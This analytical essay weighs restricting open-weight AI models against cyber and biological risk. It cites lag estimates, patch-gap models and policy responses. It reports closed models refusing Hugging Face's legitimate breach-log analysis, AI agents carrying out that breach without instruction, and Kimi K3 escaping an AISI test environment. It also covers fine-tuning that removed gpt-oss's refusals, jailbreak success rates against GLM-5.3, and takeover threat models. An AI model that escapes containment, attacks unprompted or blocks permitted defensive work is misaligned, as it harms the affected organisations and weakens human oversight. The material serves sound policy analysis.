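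The model leaves out what attackers learn from patches. Suppose defenders take one month to release each patch and users take another two months to install it. Suppose also that attackers with a tool like exploit_agent can use every flaw as soon as its patch appears. When both sides have AI, adding these assumptions to the model raises the number of exposed flaws after three months from 271 to 533. The number after a year rises only from 96 to 110, because defenders have few flaws left to patch by then.

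Developers add code constantly, and the new flaws in it would also keep the numbers from falling so close to zero. The long-run benefit therefore depends on whether developers find flaws before release at least as fast as they create them. Even eight exposed flaws may be enough for an attacker if one of them is in the right place.

The last two rows show two possible effects of a restriction. If it kept AI from attackers but not defenders, 29 flaws would be exposed after a year. If attackers got round it and defenders didn't, 497 would be exposed. If both sides had AI, the number would be 96. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on whom it stops.

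### When safeguards stopped the defenders

In the Hugging Face incident, safeguards on closed models blocked defenders. When the company tried to use these models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, they refused because its requests included real attack commands and exploits. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

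By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the attackers' data, which included some of the company's passwords and keys, on its own systems. An approved account with a closed provider would have avoided the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send that data to another company. The attack had come from one of the leading providers, though Hugging Face didn't know that yet.

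Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also claimed the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. I put little weight on that claim without an independent check.

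Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion. It said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Anthropic already lets security professionals apply for access without some of its safeguards, but defenders who apply in the middle of a break-in may get access too late.

The incident is good evidence that a capable open model can help defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights for the model that is best at hacking, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read logs, which doesn't require a model that can find zero-days. Hugging Face also has the unusual advantage of employing AI specialists and owning suitable hardware, whereas a small hospital would probably need someone else to run the model.

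### Why biology may favour attackers more

In a July 2026 Anthropic statement replying to the companies' letter on open weights, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave an example from biology rather than hacking. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He said testing before release should settle such questions.

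The Covid vaccines also show that testing, manufacturing and distribution are the slow parts of the defence. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until eleven months later, after trials. Making and distributing enough doses for the world took longer still. AI might speed up design, but design was already quick. Software has a similar problem because AI finds flaws faster than people fix them, but the problem is milder because a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy.

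Defenders against a virus are also unlikely to reach the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. A software maker can find and remove flaws in its own code before anyone attacks, but nobody can redesign the human body, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another. Some defences, such as clean indoor air and good masks, work against many viruses, but installing and distributing them widely would take years.

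Hacking is more worrying than biological weapons in some ways. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker can do everything from a computer. AI-assisted hacking is also already happening, so its harm is less speculative. And some software, such as the controls of a power station that can't shut down for an update, is nearly as hard to defend as the human body.

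Hacking ability is a weaker reason to restrict a model than the ability to help design a pandemic virus. Much of the value of a model that hacks well comes from defenders using it to prevent the same harm, and a restriction gives up some of that value. A model that could help design a pandemic virus would be less useful to defenders, because they could not deploy most of the resulting defenses in time. Hacking can still justify a restriction, and the case is strongest when a new model makes exploits much easier to write, patches are far behind, and the restriction leaves defenders with the tools they need.

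## What withholding a model achieves when rivals are months behind

Even a restriction that leaves defenders with good tools achieves little if attackers can soon get the same ability from another model. The argument for restriction therefore also depends on its third and fourth premises, that the restriction prevents or delays the harm and that its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it avoids. Open models have recently come close to the best closed ones within months, so withholding one model mostly just delays attackers.

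### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Zhang takes the idea from Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who applied it to open models. Absolute risk also includes the harm that attackers could have done with other tools. Suppose attackers would do $10 billion of damage a year with existing models, and $10.5 billion if a developer released one more. The new model's marginal risk is $0.5 billion a year, even if every attacker switches to it.

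Marginal risk is the better measure for one developer deciding whether to release a model, because withholding the model can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. But it can mislead when many developers use it in turn. If each of them releases any model that raises expected damage by less than 10%, eight releases in a row could more than double the damage, even though each model added little.

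The result also depends on the baseline, which Zhang notes is hard to agree on. A developer that compares its new model with the best closed models will find a smaller marginal risk than one that compares it with models anyone can download. The comparison with closed models is fair only if attackers can get past those models' safeguards.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI considered both kinds of risk before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025. The main danger was that attackers could retrain the model, so testing only the version planned for release would have missed it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore retrained the model themselves. They assumed a skilled team of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

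In one round of training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser. They blocked websites containing the solutions. They then tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of training and on five simulated networks.

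The hacking training barely helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches.

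Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner.

For hacking, this is better evidence of low absolute risk than of low marginal risk. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology, but only with o3 on hacking. They may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data contained no real zero-days and they used fairly simple software to run the model. An attacker with the weights can also wait for better training methods.

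The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, but they warned developers to consider absolute risk as well. Otherwise a series of open models, each only slightly riskier than the last, could reach the "High" or "Critical" level.

Open models have improved a great deal since then. In the summer of 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on networks that OpenAI considered easy.

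### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI estimates the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases.

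The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated networks. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few, and because a model that stalls may be bad at long-term planning rather than hacking. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks.

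Estimates of how far the newer GLM-5.3 lags differ. NIST, which includes CAISI, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag using Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Open model | Who estimated the lag | Basis | Lag |
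|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | internal tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, in The Straits Times | its own assessment | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber-ECI | 6–7 months |

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If rivals are four months behind, GLM-5.3 should have caught up with Mythos Preview, but if they are six or seven months behind, it should only have reached the level of models from January or February.

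Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had predicted that this ability would spread.

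Irregular's results suggest a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models of the autumn. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 bug-finding runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GLM-5.3 may therefore do worse on unfamiliar software. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look too short or too long.

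A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The leading American models gained full control on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. By December the best closed models had moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, never did.

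When models improve faster, each month of lag means a larger gap in ability. AISI estimated in late 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means the best closed models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open ones. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open models may therefore be fewer months behind than before but no closer in ability.

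### Whether open models make the debate moot

In June 2026 Uren argued that open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren agreed with them that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking models from criminals, and he wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

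His argument is strong for routine hacking, which withholding the very best model does little to stop. By June, newer models had already overtaken the ones that the hacker in Addis Ababa used. Uren thinks the hacker could have automated as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own computer. That is a judgement rather than a test result, but Vapor Panda later ran most of its campaign on DeepSeek.

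Uren's argument was weaker for difficult exploits, which were a large part of Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview. A month after he wrote, the best open model still could not use any of ExploitBench's flaws to take full control. GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards, so he was right that open models were catching up, but he expected it too early. The same question has since come up with GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model.

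Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather strengthen the security of governments and companies, though he expects that to be hard too. A few months' delay would give them more time, so his own recommendation is a reason to value a temporary restriction.

AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If this holds up, hardware would be less of an obstacle. A test of this claim also needs to check whether the models dismiss harmless code, because a model that called all code vulnerable would recognise every showcased flaw but be useless for finding new ones.

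The security company A Security ran a test closer to this in November. It gave each model the same 100 leads on websites with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Both matched or beat all five closed models in the test, though none of those came from Anthropic. A Security had built the websites for the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

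A model can be good at finding flaws and still fail to exploit difficult ones. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested models on a web flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's own system scored 53% to 61%, which suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. But GLM-5.2 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

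Open models have also come close to the best restricted ones at attacking some simulated networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on reporting by *WIRED*, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, compared with about 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved users. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, and DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives to the OpenAI model's 27.

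Together these tests suggest that withholding a model delays difficult exploits and long attacks the most, and the search for ordinary web flaws the least. The restriction would have little effect on criminals who rely on ordinary flaws.

### What defenders can do with a temporary lead

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI system reaching a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She argues that society should use this time to prepare its defences, since it can't expect to contain the ability forever. AISI similarly values the open-weight lag as "preparation time" for defenders.

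How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining exposed systems every h months. If attackers catch up after L months, defenders will by then have fixed this share:

share fixed = 1 − 2^(−L/h)

If the number of exposed systems halves every three months, defenders fix 75% of them during a six-month lead. If halving takes a year, they fix only 29% in that time.

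| Lead over attackers | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| 4 months | 94% | 60% | 21% |
| 6 months | 98% | 75% | 29% |
| 12 months | over 99% | 94% | 50% |

Z.ai's two-week delay is in the first row. It would have achieved little unless defenders were very fast, although Z.ai could choose which organisations to warn first.

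Only the ratio of the lead L to the repair time h matters, so halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the lead. This is useful for a government that can't slow down foreign developers but can pay people to write and install patches.

Defenders can't fix flaws they don't know about, so withholding a model from everyone gains time that they may not be able to use. Giving selected defenders early access lets them start. They still have to get the fixes to everyone else, and Project Glasswing found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers patched them.

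Some systems also never get fixed. If 20% of all systems are never updated, a six-month lead with an h of three months protects 60% of them instead of 75%. In a personal blog post, *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that installing patches is harder than writing them. Updating critical systems may require an in-person visit or a careful staged rollout to avoid an outage, so h for a power station could easily be longer than the lead.

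Open-source projects sometimes publish a fix in their code before they ship the update, so attackers can start studying the fix before users can install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Defenders may have months before open models can find difficult flaws on their own, but much less time once a fix for one of those flaws is public.

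Some evidence suggests that defenders have used their lead. A paper summarized by Mediafax covers 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms without access, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Outside researchers who had been looking for bugs in these firms' products moved on to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have spread.

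However, the increase was only about 40% when the 13 firms were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which are probably more similar to them. Anthropic had also chosen the 13 firms, and computers can remain vulnerable after a flaw is disclosed. Epoch AI judged in July that the most capable models had so far mostly helped security, probably because access was restricted.

### How restrictions leak

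The lead ends early if attackers get around the restriction. They can do this with jailbreaks, though a jailbreak may unlock only a little of what a model can do, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. This suggests that a hosted model's safeguards can at least stop casual attackers. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and determined attackers would try more than simple techniques.

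Theft of the weights would be worse, though how much worse would depend on the thief. A spy agency would probably keep the model to itself, so ordinary criminals would still have to wait. A thief who published the weights would give everyone access at once, ending the lead.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These are allegations, and Moonshot had little time to copy Fable,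 because Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is much better at general tasks than at exploits. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so a rival that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of it. If so, the filters slow the spread of hacking ability to other models as well as stopping individual attackers.

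But a rival can develop the ability without copying it. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking, which no filter on an American model can prevent.

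### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can keep useful tools from defenders. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models, which some people want for other security reasons, would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the July break-in.

Defenders also use open models to look for flaws before attackers do. The security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month hacking contest in the summer of 2026, Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. The contestants searched for weaknesses in the networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other businesses.

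Gated access gives the developer power over other companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 Glasswing firms in the paper that Mediafax describes, so other banks had to compete with it without the same tool. A developer could favour its customers or investors this way, even if it chose the first group for good reasons. Zhang lists decentralised power as one benefit of open weights. Several independent gatekeepers, or a public body that handled applications, might reduce the developer's power without opening the model to everyone.

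Most of the uses lost when a model is withheld have nothing to do with hacking. According to AISI, open models are useful because people can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and study them for safety research. A company that builds a product on an open model also knows that the developer can't change or withdraw the model.

Open models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of two Claude models. Low prices also help attackers, but they matter most to a school or small charity that could not otherwise afford to check its own systems.

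A permanent ban on open weights would give up their advantages for good. When a developer with a short lead withholds only its own model, the costs and benefits both end once a rival releases an equally capable open model. In an invented example, if withholding prevents $300 million of damage a month and costs defenders and other users $100 million a month, it is worth $200 million a month, whether the rival takes two months or ten. If the two figures were swapped, withholding would do more harm than good from the start.

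The length of the lead matters more for one-off costs. If setting up a system to vet users cost $500 million, the lead in this example would have to last more than two and a half months to pay for it. The system might pay off sooner if defenders used the lead to fix flaws, because those flaws would stay fixed after the rival model arrived.

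## How much openness each view allows

A ban on powerful open models would impose costs from its first day, while the hacking it prevented might still be months away. In August 2026 Scott Alexander argued in his Astral Codex Ten essay that people worried about AI should not spend their effort on such a ban yet. His argument has four premises:

1. Societies resist preparing for a disaster, but they react quickly, and perhaps too strongly, once the first harm has occurred.
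2. Criminals using open models to hack will do limited, visible damage long before they threaten society as a whole.
3. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would give no such notice, and preparing for one could take years.
4. Campaigners have limited political influence, and fighting open weights now would use it all up and still fail.

He concludes that campaigners should say publicly what they expect to happen, leave the response to governments, and save their influence for dangers that nobody can deal with afterwards.

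This is advice to campaigners and does not imply that governments should wait too. Alexander accepts good policies that happen to hurt open models, as long as their supporters admit the damage. He doubts open weights can last. But he thinks they could let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms, so he wants to give defenders a chance to show they can cope.

### Whether governments act after the first harm

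Alexander's examples for the first premise are 9/11, Covid and the Hugging Face attack. The rest of 2026 also tests the premise, because hackers were already using open models. In August, Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malicious software. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, but the increase was the sort of visible harm that Alexander expects to provoke a response.

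The US government responded to the risks of AI that summer without restricting open weights. In June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. On 4 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, officials discussed the details with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the testing scheme was voluntary and covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability.

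The exemption makes some sense as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which came from a closed developer's agents. It makes less sense as protection against criminals, because only a closed developer can fix its safeguards after release. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

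In November officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of punishing or restricting the Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that two Republican committee chairmen wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, mainly to reduce American dependence on China. Neither measure would stop criminals from downloading the models.

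China began considering restrictions before the Hugging Face attack. By 8 July officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One reason was concern about what Mythos, a rival's model, could do, rather than any damage it had done. The US directive against Fable 5 likewise followed a jailbreak, not an attack. Governments can therefore act before anyone is hurt, at least when they also have strategic reasons.

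In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) asked in August why Beijing still allowed open releases when it could easily stop them. He doubted that it feared dissidents using AI, because the state already watches who communicates online. He thought that cyber threats to China's own interests could one day lead Beijing to restrict releases, but had not yet done so. Meanwhile, open models gave Chinese companies foreign users and put pressure on expensive American rivals.

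The draft export controls came two months later, one day before Vapor Panda began its campaign. They would increase oversight of open releases without ending them. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes the automatic licences for open-source AI as immediate approval on filing. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

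The first harms led neither government to ban open weights. Alexander could still be right, since he expects a ban only after billions of dollars of damage, and nobody has yet traced that much to open models. But the lack of a ban so far makes his confidence in a quick reaction seem too high. Both governments want the economic benefits of open models, and those benefits will remain after the next attack.

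It may also be hard to show that an open model was responsible. According to iTnews, ARTEX can work with models from several companies, and CrowdStrike could not identify one of the two that Vapor Panda used. Extra losses could also build up steadily, even to hundreds of billions of dollars, without any single event that forced a government to act.

### Whether hacking gives more notice than a takeover

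The second premise holds up well for criminals, because ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, but it is weaker for states. A country that kept hidden access to a rival's power grid until a war began would be acting much like Japan before Pearl Harbor, which is Alexander's comparison for an AI takeover. By his reasoning, that danger deserves preparation in advance. But it is a better reason to protect power grids than to ban open weights, since a powerful state can build or steal its own model.

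Alexander points out that closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones. This gives people time to see what is coming, even if open models become much better at hacking too suddenly for small attacks to serve as a warning. But people have to use that time, and if he is right that societies ignore dangers until someone gets hurt, a government may not act on a closed model's high score on a hacking test. The early warning would mostly help companies that were already willing to prepare.

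Alexander's third premise, that a takeover would come without notice, is in tension with his example of a harm that moved people, the Hugging Face attack. AI agents carried out that attack without anyone telling them to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to attack other companies. Alexander is describing a superintelligence that could judge exactly when it would win, but less capable systems might try to take over too early and reveal the problem.

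Even if an AI takeover gave some warning, it would leave less time to respond than a hacking attack. A company can start patching on the day it learns of an attack, but if making AI reliably safe takes years of research, a few months' warning would be too late. This difference in response time is a better reason to treat the two dangers differently than the claim that a takeover would give no warning.

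Good evidence supports the fourth premise, that opposing open weights is politically damaging. Microsoft says the July letter supporting them now has more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was accused of protecting its business just for not signing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

But campaigners may have more influence now than they did in August. In November Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). However, those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than model weights.

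### What waiting costs

The most serious objection to waiting is that a ban cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. ARTEX's withdrawn code likewise still circulates, including in a commercial edition. Özcan and colleagues warn that without systematic testing, people may learn that an open model was dangerous only after someone has misused it.

Alexander partly answers this in a footnote about a different question, where he says that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it the way a leading developer could. If so, a published model's hacking ability stays roughly the same while defenders keep fixing flaws, so the damage it does should fall.

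How much damage it does in total depends on how fast it falls. Suppose attackers do D dollars of extra damage a month, a government takes w months to ban further releases, and from then on the monthly damage halves every h months. The total is:

total damage = D × (w + h ÷ 0.69)

In an invented example, hacking causes $1 billion of damage a month for six months before anyone acts, and the damage then starts to fall. The total is about $10 billion if the damage halves every three months and $23 billion if it halves every year. Acting sooner would save at most $6 billion in either case. Fixing systems faster, so that the damage halves every three months instead of every year, would save about $13 billion. Someone who follows Alexander's advice on open weights therefore still has a strong reason to campaign for better patching.

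Waiting harms people who did not choose it, including hospital patients and small companies that may never have used an open model. Alexander admits that his position sounds callous, but replies that a campaign for an early ban would fail and so would not save them. That answer depends entirely on his fourth premise. It also applies only to campaigners, not to a minister or developer who could prevent the harm.

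Liability rules could move some of the cost to developers. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for such rules, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Liability would be hard to enforce for open weights, because a victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and its developer might be in another country. Incident reporting seems more useful to anyone who plans to wait for the first harm, since waiting helps only if people notice the harm and can trace its cause.

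A government could also react badly. The June directive was meant to keep foreigners from using two models, but it led Anthropic to cut off everyone. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, warns that rules made in fear are hard to undo. He expects limits on open models to loosen more slowly than limits on closed ones, partly because closed developers have better lobbyists. Legislators could reduce the danger by deciding in advance how much harm would trigger which restriction, but that would use some of the early political effort Alexander wants to save.

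### Whether biological attacks would give a warning

Biological weapons are the hardest case for a policy of waiting. Alexander observes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. The median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and familiar agents such as anthrax are poorly suited to mass killing. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone might then kill two people with an anthrax letter instead of one, and governments would panic and ban everything.

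He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attempts between the two levels. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months and AI-assisted attacks happened at random about once every two years, the interval would last three years, with a 22% chance of no attacks. If effectiveness doubled every month, the interval would last nine months and the chance would be 69%. These rates are invented, but even 22% is a high chance of missing the warning when the next attack could kill millions.

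Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would raise the chance of an early, small one. But attacks may become more effective in sudden jumps. A contagious virus differs in kind from an anthrax letter because it spreads from person to person, so the first successful release could cause a pandemic.

Failed attempts to misuse an open model might also go unnoticed. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned them. Anthropic could do this partly because the model runs under its control. The developer of an open model would have no such records of how people used it.

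His other reply is that damage from hacking will alert governments first. That warning would help only if governments responded by restricting dangerous open models in general. If they only required developers to remove hacking skills, models could keep any dangerous biological knowledge.

### The case against early restrictions

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the companies' July letter, also argues that governments should wait, but it is more optimistic than Alexander. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It supports safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes "premature restrictions". It does not say how much harm there would have to be before a restriction was no longer premature, so a government could agree with the whole letter and still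 not know when to act.

The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which see a lot of attacks and still favour open models. Many of the others have money at stake because they build products on such models or sell chips or cloud services to people who run them.

The companies compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison works for research but not for repairs. Software users benefit from a fix by installing the new version, but if a published model turns out to have a dangerous ability, attackers can keep using the old version. Weights are also much harder to inspect than code, because people can't tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers.

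Lambert made a more detailed case in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled earlier fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 that had passed. He accused critics of turning a specific worry about hacking into a general case against open models. He thought a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models gave people time to monitor new abilities while keeping open models useful. AISI later estimated that the delay for hacking was 4 to 7 months, which leaves less time than he was counting on.

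He also expected the cost of hardware to keep the strongest models from most attackers. He guessed that a model with eight trillion parameters would need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day to run, though he warned readers not to rely on the figures. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters and came close to Mythos in Anthropic's exploit tests, so the hardware barrier turned out to be lower than he suggested. But he correctly predicted that open models might keep up better in coding, and perhaps in hacking, than in general ability.

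Lambert concedes that hacking may be a red line beyond which releasing open weights becomes "morally grey". He wanted researchers to find out whether open models were keeping pace with closed ones in hacking and how much Project Glasswing had improved security. If open models were keeping pace and security had improved little, he wanted better monitoring of narrow abilities and, if necessary, an attempt to regulate those abilities. Open models have since stayed within months of closed ones, and Glasswing has found far more flaws than maintainers have fixed. By his standards, the case for regulating hacking ability is stronger now than in April.

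Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, still opposes a ban by one country. He points out that if the United States banned a Chinese model, criminals could easily get it elsewhere, while law-abiding American defenders would lose it. This is a strong objection to banning the use of a model that is already public, but it is weaker against stopping an American developer from publishing a model that no rival can match, because criminals would have no equivalent to download.

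Lambert adds that closed models are less secure than people assume, since outsiders got into Mythos Preview even when few organisations had access. He thinks a company with a truly dangerous model should not offer it as a service that customers can query directly. That goes too far, because a developer that discovers an intruder can cut off their access, which is impossible once the weights are public.

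### Testing every capable model

Dario Amodei agrees with Lambert that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. In his July statement for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret.

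Misuse and alignment problems are his secondary concern, and he thinks open weights may increase those risks. He proposes compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

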